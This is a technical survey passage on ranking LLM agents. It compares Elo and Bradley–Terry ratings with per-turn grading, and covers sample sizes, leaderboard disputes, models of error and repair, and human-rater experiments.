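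Measuring the judge's effect on a ranking requires a second judge or human votes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares LLM judges with human voters on the same pairs of systems. To estimate how many matches a judge needs, it repeatedly samples 25, 50 and 100 matches per pair and counts how often each sample picks the system favoured by the full set of human votes. If the judge is unbiased and the better system's true win rate is 60 per cent, that system should win a majority in about 85, 90 and 97 per cent of samples, respectively. If the judge prefers the weaker system, a larger sample makes the wrong result look more certain.

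### Pairing agents of similar strength

A match is most informative when its result is hard to predict. The information it adds about the rating gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's chance of winning. A match with a 75 per cent favourite gives three quarters as much information as one between equals, and a match with a 90 per cent favourite gives a little over a third as much.

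Evaluators save much more by leaving out matches between agents whose order is already clear. Suppose two of ten agents are 20 points apart and the other eight are rated far from both. Separating the two takes about 2,400 matches between them. A full round robin would need up to 45 times as many matches for the same confidence, because only one match in 45 would be between those two, and lopsided matches against the other eight would add little information about the gap. In a typical adaptive schedule, the evaluator runs a short round robin, calculates the intervals, gives the next batch of matches to pairs whose intervals still overlap, and repeats.

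Adaptive pairing has its own risks. If a single rating cannot capture an agent's strength, the agent's rating depends on its opponents, as when GPT OSS 120B gained more than 100 points in *HumorRank* after the schedule changed. Adaptive pairing also needs some matches between strong and weak agents to connect the two ends of the scale. Stopping early is a third risk. An evaluator who tests for significance five times as the matches come in, and stops at the first positive result, will find a difference between two equal agents about 14 per cent of the time instead of 5. Setting the number of matches in advance or using a stricter threshold for each test avoids this.

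### Re-analysing recorded votes

Several studies have recalculated ratings from existing votes in different ways. Because the votes stay the same, any change in the ranking must come from the calculation.

*Elo Uncovered* simulated 1,000 results between two models, with a true win rate of 51, 55 or 60 per cent for the better model, and shuffled their order up to 10,000 times. At 60 per cent, a single order clearly showed the right winner, but near 50 per cent the two ratings kept crossing. Averaging over about 100 shuffled orders steadied the ratings, and further shuffles made little difference, so the paper recommends at least 100.

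The study then used human votes on up to 400 prompts. One version of Google's Flan model beat a smaller one 64 to 36 per cent, and its lead hardly depended on the order of the matches or the K-factor. Two versions of another model, Dolly, finished at 51 to 49, and their ranking was unstable until the researchers averaged the ratings over 100 shuffles. Averaging stabilised the ranking but added no evidence about which model was better. With 400 votes the standard error of a win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so two equal models would often produce a 51 per cent result. An evaluator needs about 19,600 matches to detect a true win rate of 51 per cent.

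*Elo Uncovered* also shows that a small K-factor can produce the wrong ranking, even though it reduces the fluctuation. In one simulation A beat B 51 per cent of the time, B beat C 75 per cent of the time, and A never met C. With K = 1, B's averaged rating was 20 points above A's. All three had started at 1400, and B had climbed by beating C, but the ratings moved so slowly that A had not caught up when the matches ended. With K = 16, A finished 7 points ahead of B, almost exactly the gap a 51 per cent win rate implies.

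Averaging over far more shuffles of the match order may still not produce a stable ranking. In *Ranking Unraveled*, two runs at K = 25 ranked some models differently, even though each averaged across 10,000 orders of the same results.

The same study compared four rating systems on two sets of votes. The first set had 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model. The second, from a tool called SLAM, had 2,858 votes on 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model. The systems were Elo, Bradley–Terry, a Markov chain ranking and Glicko. In the Markov chain ranking, imaginary walkers move from model to model and tend towards the winners. Glicko extends Elo by also storing a rating deviation for each player, which measures how uncertain the rating is and shrinks as the player completes more matches.

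| System | Clear three-way orders kept, Arena | Clear three-way orders kept, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The first two columns give the share of cases in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, and the ranking put A, B and C in that order. The last two measure how well ratings fitted to three quarters of the votes predicted the number of wins in the remaining quarter, with 1 as a perfect score.

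The choice of rating system made little difference on the balanced SLAM data. The percentages are consistent with 120 three-way cases, so Bradley–Terry and Elo would differ by only five. The systems differed more on Arena's uneven data, where the ranks from Elo and the Markov chain had a correlation of 0.74. The researchers recommend Bradley–Terry for small, controlled tests and Glicko for large, uneven ones, where a new model with a few lucky wins might otherwise rank too high.

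Elo's better prediction score on Arena is surprising because Elo only approximates the Bradley–Terry fit. The measure compares counts of wins rather than probabilities, which may partly explain the result. The result is a weak reason to prefer Elo, especially since the researchers advise against it.

### Voters who disagree

In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) re-analysed early Arena votes, keeping only voters who had voted at least 50 times, which left 4,321 votes by 42 people on 20 models. They compared the average of 1,000 shuffled Elo runs with a single Bradley–Terry fit. The two methods predicted votes about equally well and produced similar rankings, but a few models of similar strength changed places. Elo ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, partly because Koala had many wins over weak models, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranked Vicuna-7B higher.

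The reversal doesn't prove that Vicuna was better. Each model played about 430 matches, and even in a balanced schedule the margin of error on the gap between two of 20 models would be about ±45 points. The evidence is weaker still because the votes came from 42 people, who each cast about 100.

Liu and colleagues went on to give each voter k a number θk, which sets how closely that person's votes follow the overall ranking. The probability that the voter prefers model i to model j becomes

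`1/(1 + e^(−θk × (Ri − Rj)))`

A voter with a high θ usually picks the higher-rated model, one with θ near zero votes almost at random, and one with a negative θ tends to pick the lower-rated model. The method estimates the ratings and the θ values together. It predicted votes slightly better than the plain fit, with a mean squared error of 0.1208 against 0.1234. The researchers also ran simulations in which they flipped or randomised some voters' choices. In most of these, the method's ranking changed about 30 per cent as much as the rankings from the other two methods.

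This is a sensible defence against careless or malicious voters, but it treats disagreement as a lack of ability. If most customers forgive an agent that corrects its own mistake, while a minority consider any false confirmation unacceptable, the minority would get low θ values and their votes would count for less. Whether this improves the ranking depends on whether their standard is a mistake or a legitimate preference, which cannot be determined from the votes alone.

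### A first place that two votes can change

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. On Arena's data, removing two votes, or 0.003 per cent of the total, changed which model came first.

Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Because of the exact refit, each reported change is real, though the search can miss others. The method takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

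Those two votes were the ones whose removal would change the ranking most, and removing two at random would almost never change it. Still, the result shows that the top two models were practically tied. If A has beaten B in W of n matches and lost in L, erasing its lead takes W − L deletions, and the lead is statistically significant only if W − L is above about 1.96√n. After 1,000 matches, erasing a barely significant lead would take about 60 deletions, so a lead that disappears after two is no evidence that one model is better.

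The percentage of votes removed is a less reliable guide. A barely significant lead equals 6 per cent of the votes after 1,000 matches but only 0.2 per cent after a million, so in a very large data set a sound result can depend on a tiny percentage of the votes.

Rankings from MT-bench, a set of multi-turn questions, were noticeably harder to change than Arena's. Huang and colleagues think MT-bench's expert judges and carefully written prompts are the likely reason. Replacing human voters with LLM judges did not make rankings consistently more or less fragile.

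### Unequal sampling and private tests

The calculations so far assume that every agent's result is published. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that this was not true of Arena. They examined 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

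One complaint was that Arena sampled some companies' models much more than others. Between January and March 2025, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent. If a tenfold difference lasted, the less sampled model's confidence interval would be about three times as wide. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to return to the sampling plan in its own 2024 paper, which gave priority to pairs with few votes and uncertain results. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. That is a reasonable aim for a public website, but a different schedule would settle the ranking faster.

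The more serious complaint was that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4. Even if all the versions were equally good, the highest score would be too high, because the company would be picking the luckiest. The expected maximum of 27 equal versions is about two standard errors above their true rating. With 2,000 votes per version, one standard error is about 8 points if the opponents' ratings are well known, so the published score would be about 16 points too high on average.

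In one passage, Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The calculation above, with 3,000 votes for each of the 50 versions, gives about 14 points before allowing for ties, so LMArena's figure is more plausible for versions of equal quality. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is genuine, because the company has found a better model.

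The Cohere team also submitted two identical copies of its Aya Vision 8B model to Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Both intervals were about ±20 points, so the standard error of the difference was about 15. Two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart by chance about one time in four. The experiment shows that equally good models can be ranked several places apart, but it is only weak evidence that Arena's scores are less reliable than their intervals suggest.

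The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first public reply avoided the main issue, that companies could discard low scores without anyone seeing them. LMArena later promised to mark a score as provisional if the provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. If the earlier votes still count and there are as many of them as fresh ones, the fresh votes halve the boost from luck, but they don't show how the other versions did.

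Singh and colleagues also simulated the removal of an old model. Four models played 1,000 battles mostly on one type of task, then 1,000 mostly on another, and some models were much better at one type than the other. Removing one model after the first half changed the final order. Adding votes does not help here, because the old and new votes measure different mixtures of skills. An arena where conversations gradually get longer would have the same problem if it retired some agents while most votes were still on single replies.

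### Ranges of ranks

Arena now shows how uncertain each model's position is. LMArena's ranking method gives every model a raw rank, which is its position by score, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst position it could plausibly hold. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above the model's own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is higher than the model's lower limit.

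In LMArena's example, model C is third by score. Only model A's interval lies entirely above C's, so C's best rank is 2. The intervals of A, B, D and E all reach above the bottom of C's, so its worst rank is 5. When the site introduced the method, four models had rank spreads that included first place: Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest score, and three Claude models.

Before this change, Arena showed only the best plausible rank. That favoured models with few votes, because their wider intervals overlapped with those of more models above them. Two models with the same score could therefore have different ranks.

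Rank spreads are cautious, in that they can overlap even when two models' ratings differ significantly. Suppose two ratings are 30 points apart and each has an interval of ±18. The intervals overlap, so the models' rank spreads do too. But if the errors are independent, the margin on the gap is 18 × √2, or about 25 points, so the 30-point difference is significant. The extra caution is reasonable for a table with hundreds of models, where some pairs will look different by chance. Someone choosing between two agents should calculate the interval for the gap between them.

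### Order, first place and gaps

A ranking can be stable in its order, in its top place or in the gaps between agents, and each kind of stability needs a different amount of data. To check the order, evaluators often split the results in two and compare the rankings from each half using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Splitting Draxler and colleagues' openings this way gave a correlation of 0.989. But some of the 167 entries were barely coherent, and ratings ran from 58 to 1264, so most of the order was easy to get right. Near the top, Llama 3.2 3B was rated 1158 and Qwen2.5 3B 1149, with intervals of about ±35, and their order was still undecided after thousands of matches.

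Tests with fewer matches give more mixed results. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) had agents play strategy board games, with 48 three-player matches per game. The researchers split each game's matches into halves, so each agent appeared about six times in each half. On average, the two halves ranked roughly 73 per cent of pairs of agents in the same order (a mean Kendall's tau of 0.469), where chance would give 50 per cent. In one game, Splendor, the figure was about 59 per cent.

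The rankings in *SocialGym* (2026), which tests social skills in 18 multi-agent games, look much steadier. A random fifth of its episodes, 800 in all, reproduced the overall ranking with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Rankings for single games used 54 episodes per model, and the median correlation between the full ranking and a resampled one was at least 0.90 in every game except Dead Last, where it was 0.66. These tests are easier than splitting the data, because the sample and the full ranking share some episodes and therefore some of the same luck. The models may also have differed more in skill.

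An evaluator who only wants to find the best agent can ignore the order further down. In *DataTrace* (2026), agents traced faults in data systems to their cause over 128 episodes. The top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated 1588, with an interval from 1500 to 1675, clearly above the rest. The bottom two were also clearly separate, at 1229 and 1157, but the intervals in the middle overlapped. *DataTrace* therefore recommends reading the ratings as bands of skill. Two repeats of the test agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that new episodes would add more information than further repeats.

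Stable gaps require the most matches. Estimating the gap between two agents to within ±10 points takes about 4,600 decisive matches, though far fewer can show which agent is better. If two agents are equally good, their order will keep changing at random however often an evaluator repeats the test, but their estimated gap will settle close to zero. An evaluator needs a stable gap to show that a cheaper agent is as good as the one it would replace, or to measure how many points a corrected mistake takes off an agent's rating.

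## Why the two kinds of score can disagree

Even with unlimited data, Elo ratings and per-turn scores can rank the same agents in opposite orders. Elo counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. A dialogue can also be better or worse than the average of its turns, and a per-turn grader may miss a fault that persists from one turn to the next. A change of judge, question or tasks can also reverse the order, as can chance when data are limited. Simple arithmetic shows how each cause works, and an evaluator can test for each one separately.

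### Small wins and large losses

Suppose a judge grades whole dialogues by agents A and B on the same tasks. On 70 per cent of the tasks A scores 0.2 points higher, perhaps because it is a little friendlier. On the other 30 per cent it scores 2 points lower, because it gets the booking wrong. A wins 70 per cent of the matches, which puts it 147 Elo points ahead. But its average grade is 0.46 points below B's, since 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.46.

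Both results are correct. The Elo rating depends only on how often A does better, while the mean also depends on the size of A's wins and losses. If A's losses averaged less than 0.47 points, A would lead on both scores.

*Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule for two systems, A and B. The Bradley–Terry model favours A when the median difference between their paired scores is above zero, and the mean favours A when the average difference is above zero. In the example, the median is +0.2 and the average is −0.46, so the two methods disagree. The paper also compares the methods on 296 real evaluations of translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue systems. They ordered 9 per cent of pairs of systems differently and disagreed about the best system in 40 per cent of the evaluations. Larger test sets reduced the disagreement only up to a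 point, so chance does not explain all of it.

Peyrard and colleagues recommend Bradley–Terry because a few extreme scores have little effect on it. They consider the objection that a system may do slightly worse on many easy cases and much better on a few hard ones, and answer that if the hard cases matter more, they should make up most of the test. Their advice is reasonable when extreme scores come from a faulty metric, but it works less well for customer service, where serious failures are rare and matter a lot. A test made up mostly of hard cases would no longer show how often ordinary customers get the better service.

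An evaluator can check whether margins explain a reversal by counting the higher whole-dialogue grade on each task as a win and fitting Elo ratings to the results. Both rankings then come from the same grades, so any difference between them is due to the margins. A histogram of the paired differences shows whether a few large losses are responsible. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) made a similar comparison with grades for single answers. Averaging the grades did not always give the best ranking, and Bradley–Terry did significantly better with a smaller open-source judge.

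An evaluator who has only votes needs to ask how much better the winner was. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) includes a five-point scale, with "much better" for one answer or the other at each end. Sports statisticians have had the same problem, because standard Elo gives a team the same reward for winning by 1 point or by 10. Moreland and Superdock (2018), in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, redefined what counts as a win and calculated separate ratings for each margin. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (2026) models the difference in points directly. In the example, if only a lead of at least one point counts as a win and everything else is a tie, A goes from 147 Elo points ahead to 108 behind.

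### Different ways to combine the same turn grades

The three restaurant bookings described at the start show how much depends on the way an evaluator combines turn grades.

| Rule | Corrected mistake (5, 1, 5, 5) | No mistake (4, 4, 4, 4) | Uncorrected mistake (5, 1, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Worst turn | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Last turn | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Final success | Yes | Yes | No |

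All three agents have the same mean score. The agent that made no mistake ranks first by its worst turn but last by its final turn. Only final success separates the corrected booking from the uncorrected one, and it depends on information that isn't in the grades, which is the day the restaurant has in its records.

Published tests combine turn scores in different ways. *MTU-Bench* (2024), a test of tool use, averages them, so a dialogue with one failed turn out of three scores 0.67. *MT-Bench-101* (2024) uses the lowest turn score, on the grounds that one failed response can compromise a whole dialogue when the turns are closely related. *DynaEval* (2021) tried the mean, sum, maximum and product of scores from older automatic metrics, and none of these metrics predicted people's ratings of whole dialogues well.

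Two agents can fail the same share of turns but differ greatly in how often their worst turn in a dialogue is a failure. Suppose agent A fails one turn in half of its ten-turn dialogues, and agent B fails every turn in one dialogue out of 20. Each fails 5 per cent of its turns, but 95 per cent of B's dialogues have no failures, compared with only 50 per cent of A's.

*UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) used several rules to combine scores from the same test of instruction following. Qwen3-Max scored 81.73 per cent when the researchers took means throughout, and 47.50 when they took the lowest score within each turn and across turns. GLM-5 fell from 52.63 to 7.13. The rankings mostly held, probably because the models differed widely in quality. GPT-5.4 and Gemma-4-31B changed places at the top, but each led by only about half a point, well within the margin of error.

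A rule can also account for when a mistake happens. In *SKG-Eval*, Shil and Samui (2026) argue that a plain average is too harsh on dialogues that improve and too lenient on those that get worse. Their method gives later turns more weight and then adds a bonus or penalty for the trend. With the grades rescaled from 0 to 1, the booking with a mistake in turn two scores 0.88, ahead of 0.75 for the agent that made no mistake. The same mistake in turn four would lower the score to 0.39. The rule is designed to reward recovery, and experiments would be needed to show whether human judges do the same.

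Averages of per-turn scores also favor agents that give up early, because later turns are often the difficult ones. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct had the lowest success rate on whole tasks but relatively high accuracy on single steps, because it tended to stop early when a task was hard. Averages dilute local changes too. Raising one reply from 2 to 5 adds only 0.3 to the mean of a ten-turn dialogue. When *ToolTurns* (2026) added a program that rewrote only the faulty messages of a simulated user, the average over 322 dialogues barely moved. The paper concluded that averages over whole dialogues could not detect the effect, so it measured the rewritten turns directly.

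An evaluator can apply each rule for combining turn grades to the same set of grades and see which ones reverse the order. It also helps to have the same judge grade each whole dialogue on its own. If those grades agree with the Elo ranking but the mean turn score does not, the disagreement comes from how the turn grades were combined, since the whole-dialogue grades involved no head-to-head comparison. If no rule reproduces the judge's order, the turn grades may not capture something that affects the judge's ranking.

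### Faults that persist

A per-turn grader may take points off when an agent books the wrong day, then give full marks to every later reply that is consistent with the wrong booking.

At the end of each turn, a dialogue is either sound or flawed. If it was sound before the turn, the agent introduces an error with probability e. If it was flawed, the agent repairs it with probability r. So if p is the probability that the dialogue is flawed before a turn, the probability after the turn is

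`p' = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × e`

Dialogues start out sound, so after n turns the probability of a flaw is

`e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)^n)`

Agent A makes more mistakes than agent B (e = 0.15 against 0.05) but corrects them much more often (r = 0.9 against 0.1). After ten turns, A's dialogue is sound in 86 per cent of cases and B's in 73 per cent.

Now suppose the grader gives a 2 to the turn that introduces an error and a 5 to every other turn. On average, A introduces 1.31 errors per dialogue and B introduces 0.42. Each error takes 3 points off one of the ten turns, so A averages 4.61 and B averages 4.87.

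If final success decides each match, A wins 23 per cent, B wins 10 per cent and the rest are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 56 per cent and leads by 44 Elo points. If the evaluator drops the ties, A's lead grows to 136 points. A therefore leads on Elo even though B has the higher turn scores in the same dialogues.

A also gets no credit for its repairs in the turn score. If A never repaired anything, its average would rise from 4.61 to 4.76, because in this model a dialogue that is already flawed can't lose points for a new error. But only 20 per cent of its dialogues would end in a sound state.

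Changing the numbers shows when the two rankings agree.

| Change to the model | Mean turn score (A, B) | Sound after the last turn (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.61, 4.87 | 86%, 73% |
| Every flawed turn scores 2 | 4.57, 4.46 | 86%, 73% |
| Dialogues last three turns | 4.59, 4.86 | 86%, 87% |
| A repairs with probability 0.3 | 4.67, 4.87 | 67%, 73% |
| B repairs with probability 0.4 | 4.61, 4.86 | 86%, 89% |
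| Each flawed turn has a 10% chance of making the fault permanent | 4.62, 4.87 | 77%, 70% |

A leads on both measures if the grader gives a score below about 2.9 to each turn in which an old fault persists. B leads on both if the dialogues are short, because it makes errors less often and they have little time to build up. On final success, A is ahead of B from the fourth turn onward. Over ten turns, A keeps that lead as long as it repairs more than about 41 per cent of its flawed turns, and B would catch up if it repaired about 30 per cent of its own.

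The last row allows for mistakes that an agent can't undo, such as a payment to the wrong person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model for longer tasks. If each step has a 3 per cent chance of an error and an uncorrected error has a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent, raising the repair probability from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that are sound after 100 steps from about 5 to about 60 per cent.

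All of this assumes that the judge considers only the final state. A judge who prefers error-free dialogues would favour B, which completes ten turns without an error 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for A. B would then lead by 148 Elo points.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, scored chains of tool calls and had to choose how to grade the calls after an error. In chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B got 57 per cent right when the researchers supplied a correct history, but 18 per cent when it continued from its own calls. The researchers first marked each call against a fixed answer. Under this rule, none of 869 calls after an error was marked correct, because the right values depended on numbers the models could not know. The scores therefore could not show whether a model was able to recover.

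They then rescored the same calls. The first rule had marked down every call after an error, but the second gave credit to any call that continued correctly from the wrong value. Under the second rule, Llama's calls after an error were only 15 per cent less likely to be correct than its other calls. The figure was 32 per cent for the other model they could measure, and both estimates are uncertain. Noorain and colleagues point out that a high score under the second rule no longer means that the agent completed the task.

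Real faults can stay hidden for a long time. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace where the error began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical fault occurred 18 per cent of the way through a run and became visible about two thirds of a run later. The sample included only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents recover.

Showing the grader the earlier turns helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Shil and Samui gave GPT-4o either the latest exchange alone or the whole history. With the whole history, the correlation between its session scores and human ratings on a set of long dialogues rose from 0.49 to 0.61. Its score for finding planted contradictions and topic drift rose from 47.8 to 60.4 out of 100, though that test had only six sessions.

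The most direct test is to check the true state after every turn, for example by looking at the booking in the database, and count the flawed turns that received full marks. If one agent has many more of these than the other, the per-turn scores overstate its performance relative to the other's. An evaluator can also regrade the turns given the full history or the correct answer and see whether the agents' ranking changes.

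### Chance, or a different test

Sampling error can also make the two methods disagree when both would favour the same agent with enough data. Suppose A's true average turn score is 4.62 and B's is 4.60, and the average for a single dialogue has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 dialogues each, the standard error of the difference is 0.07, so B will come out ahead 39 per cent of the time. Suppose A is also 10 Elo points better. After 400 matches, B will be ahead 28 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the two methods will rank the agents in opposite orders 45 per cent of the time.

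Per-turn and head-to-head scores often disagree when grades bunch near the top of the scale, because the agents' grades then differ little. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average grades for two sets of answers differed by 0.19 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. When asked to choose between the answers, it still picked winners, but its choices often changed when the researchers repeated the question.

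Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, repeated the same judgements ten times, with settings meant to make the judge's answers identical every time. On Arena-Hard, a set of single-turn prompts, verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed 4.9 per cent of the time. Most of these changes averaged out, and the sets of top models stayed the same in every run. But after also allowing for the limited number of prompts, four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain that changing verdicts can do little damage because judges are mostly inconsistent about closely matched pairs, where a mistake hardly affects the accuracy of the ranking.

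Changing the judge had a larger effect. Ayyagari found that Gemini and two Claude Sonnet models, acting as judges, disagreed on the order of 18 to 29 per cent of model pairs on Arena-Hard, although some of the answers were cut short, which may have affected the result. On another test, average grades differed by about 2 points out of 10 depending on the judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that a three-point gap between two models was within the range that changing the judge could produce. Switching from comparing to grading also affects rankings. In *RankJudge*, the rankings of judges from the two methods had a correlation of 0.81.

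The two kinds of score can disagree because their judges apply different criteria. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses one judge that sees only an agent's final answer and another that sees every step. The researchers told the first not to assume a fault just because it couldn't see the steps, and told the second to fail a right answer reached the wrong way. If an agent correctly refunds a customer without checking that the customer was eligible, the first judge should pass it and the second should fail it. An Elo ranking from one judge and turn scores from the other could easily disagree because of this difference alone, whatever the format of the scores. Changing the tasks can also cause disagreement, as when the error-and-repair model goes from ten turns to three.

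An evaluator can rule out most of this by using the same dialogues, judge and instructions for both methods, except that one method judges single turns and the other judges whole dialogues. Ayyagari also recommends running the judge at least five times, using more than one judge, and reporting which neighbours in the ranking are too close to separate. The evaluator can then resample the tasks repeatedly, as for a confidence interval, and recompute both rankings each time. If A leads on Elo and trails on turn scores in at least 95 per cent of the resamples, the reversal is unlikely to be due to the choice of tasks. If this happens in only half of them, the evaluator cannot conclude from the data that the methods disagree.

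## Experiments with human raters

To find out whether Elo ranking and per-turn scoring disagree, several teams have had people judge the same agents by both methods, or run similar experiments. Large differences in quality usually showed up with either method, but the order of closely matched agents often depended on which one the raters used. In one experiment, a model earned the same per-turn grades as its rival but lost 77 per cent of the head-to-head comparisons.

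### Five methods and three pairs of models

That experiment comes from Smith and colleagues, and it is still the cleanest comparison because raters from the same pool used every method on the same models. The models were versions of BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with at most 2.7 billion parameters, and they made mistakes that current agents rarely make. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence about the methods than about the size of the gaps to expect today.

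The main model had 2.7 billion parameters, extra training on dialogue, and a rule that required replies to be at least 20 tokens long (roughly 15 words). Smith and colleagues compared it with three other versions: one without the dialogue training, one without the length rule, and one with only 90 million parameters. They tested five evaluation methods. In four of them, raters either graded or compared the bots, based on either single turns or whole dialogues. In the fifth, raters compared conversations that each bot had held with itself.

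The table gives the main model's win rate when the question was which bot the rater would prefer for a long conversation.

| Opponent | Paired turns, share of turns | Paired turns, share of conversations | Paired dialogues | Paired dialogues, bots talking to themselves | Turn grades | Dialogue grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dialogue training | 82% | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
| Shorter replies | 67% | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
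| Smaller model | 52% | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |

Grades don't produce wins directly, so for the last two columns Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of grades for both models and counted how often the main model's were higher. The paired-turn figures leave out the bot's first reply, and the turn grades leave out its first two.

The model without dialogue training lost by every method, but the margin varied a great deal. A win rate of 70 per cent corresponds to a gap of 147 Elo points, and 93 per cent to about 450. Part of the difference arises because the 93 per cent figure was calculated by counting a conversation as a win if the main model won most of its turns, which exaggerates a steady advantage. Counted turn by turn, the win rate is 82 per cent, or 263 points. The sample also appears to have been small, since the published percentages fit 27 conversations. At that size,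 the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 93 per cent figure is about 77 to 98 per cent.

Even so, paired turns seem to have distinguished these two models better than paired dialogues did. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation, especially next to a sensible one, but easier to miss when reading a transcript of someone else's chat.

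### When grades and comparisons gave different orders

The disagreement is sharper for the model with shorter replies. Each of the three opponents faced only the main model, so its win rate converts directly into a rating. With the main model's rating set at 1000, the four models compare as follows.

| Model | Replies marked as engaging | Dialogue grade (1 to 5) | Elo rating from paired dialogues |
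|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 70% | 4.19 | 1000 |
| Shorter replies | 71% | 4.02 | 790 |
| Smaller model | 65% | 3.97 | 958 |
| No dialogue training | 55% | 3.30 | 853 |

The model with shorter replies ranks first on per-turn grades and last on Elo. Its one-point lead on per-turn grades is well within chance, since each model had about 400 graded replies, and its Elo position below the untrained model is also uncertain. But its Elo rating is 168 points below the smaller model's, a gap of more than four standard errors, even though its per-turn grades were at least as good.

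The main model's win rate over its twin, which writes shorter replies, was 74 per cent for paired turns and 77 per cent for paired dialogues, but the two models got similar grades for both turns and dialogues. So the result depended on whether raters compared or graded, and hardly on how much of the conversation they judged. This is probably because a long reply looks better beside a short one, while a rater who sees only the short one doesn't miss the extra words. Raters who preferred the longer replies often gave reasons that included "information" and "detailed". This disagreement between Elo and per-turn scores therefore had nothing to do with mistakes or recovery.

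The main model and the smaller model came out about even by most methods. The main model won only 26 per cent of first turns, probably because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often. It won 48 per cent of all turns and 52 per cent of those after the first, but with 39 conversations, neither figure differs reliably from half.

### What the ratings cost

After filtering out careless workers, Smith and colleagues had an average of 231 paired-turn ratings for each pair of models and each question, from 5.73 hours of work. Paired dialogues produced 324 ratings in 6.03 hours. Grading took 4.39 hours per model and produced 411 turn grades and 68 dialogue grades, because workers graded each of the six replies in a conversation but graded the whole conversation only once, at the end.

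The researchers also split each method's ratings into 45-minute blocks of work to see how much the win rate varied between blocks. The standard deviation was 6 to 9 percentage points for paired dialogues between bots talking to themselves, 8 to 11 for paired turns, 12 to 14 for turn grades and 14 to 16 for dialogue grades. Grades also depended on the day the researchers collected them, so they had to collect grades for all four models at the same time.

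No method was best for all three pairs, and Smith and colleagues say that establishing a general rule would take many more pairs. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) still cites this result to support the view that no single protocol is reliable in every setting.

### Why paired turns cannot measure recovery

In the paired-turn design, both models continue from whichever reply the rater picks. If one agent wrongly says "Thursday" and the rater picks its rival's correct "Friday", the first agent never has to correct its mistake. If the rater picks "Thursday" by oversight, either agent may get credit for correcting it later, even the one that didn't make the mistake. Paired turns therefore mainly measure how often an agent makes errors, and give little information about how often it corrects its own.

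The design can also make a weak agent look better than it is. The model without dialogue training lost 82 per cent of turns, so the better model wrote most of the replies it had to continue from. In a conversation of its own, it would have had to continue from its own confused replies.

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) left pairwise comparison of single turns out of the evaluation methods they compared, because a fair choice between two replies requires both to follow the same history. Real conversations between people and different bots never do.

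A fixed script solves that problem, but it doesn't let the model carry on a conversation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), participants chose between a model's reply and a human's at each of 23 turns. Fewer than half chose the model's reply at 20 of the turns. The share ranged from 5 per cent at turn 12 to 68 per cent at turn 19, with no significant trend across the turns. These choices show where the model's replies were weak, but not how the conversation would have gone if the model had written every reply.

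Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, used a design between the two. Participants picked their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, and typically six, they chose the better model. The researchers used the same messages for both models because separate conversations drift apart and become hard to compare.

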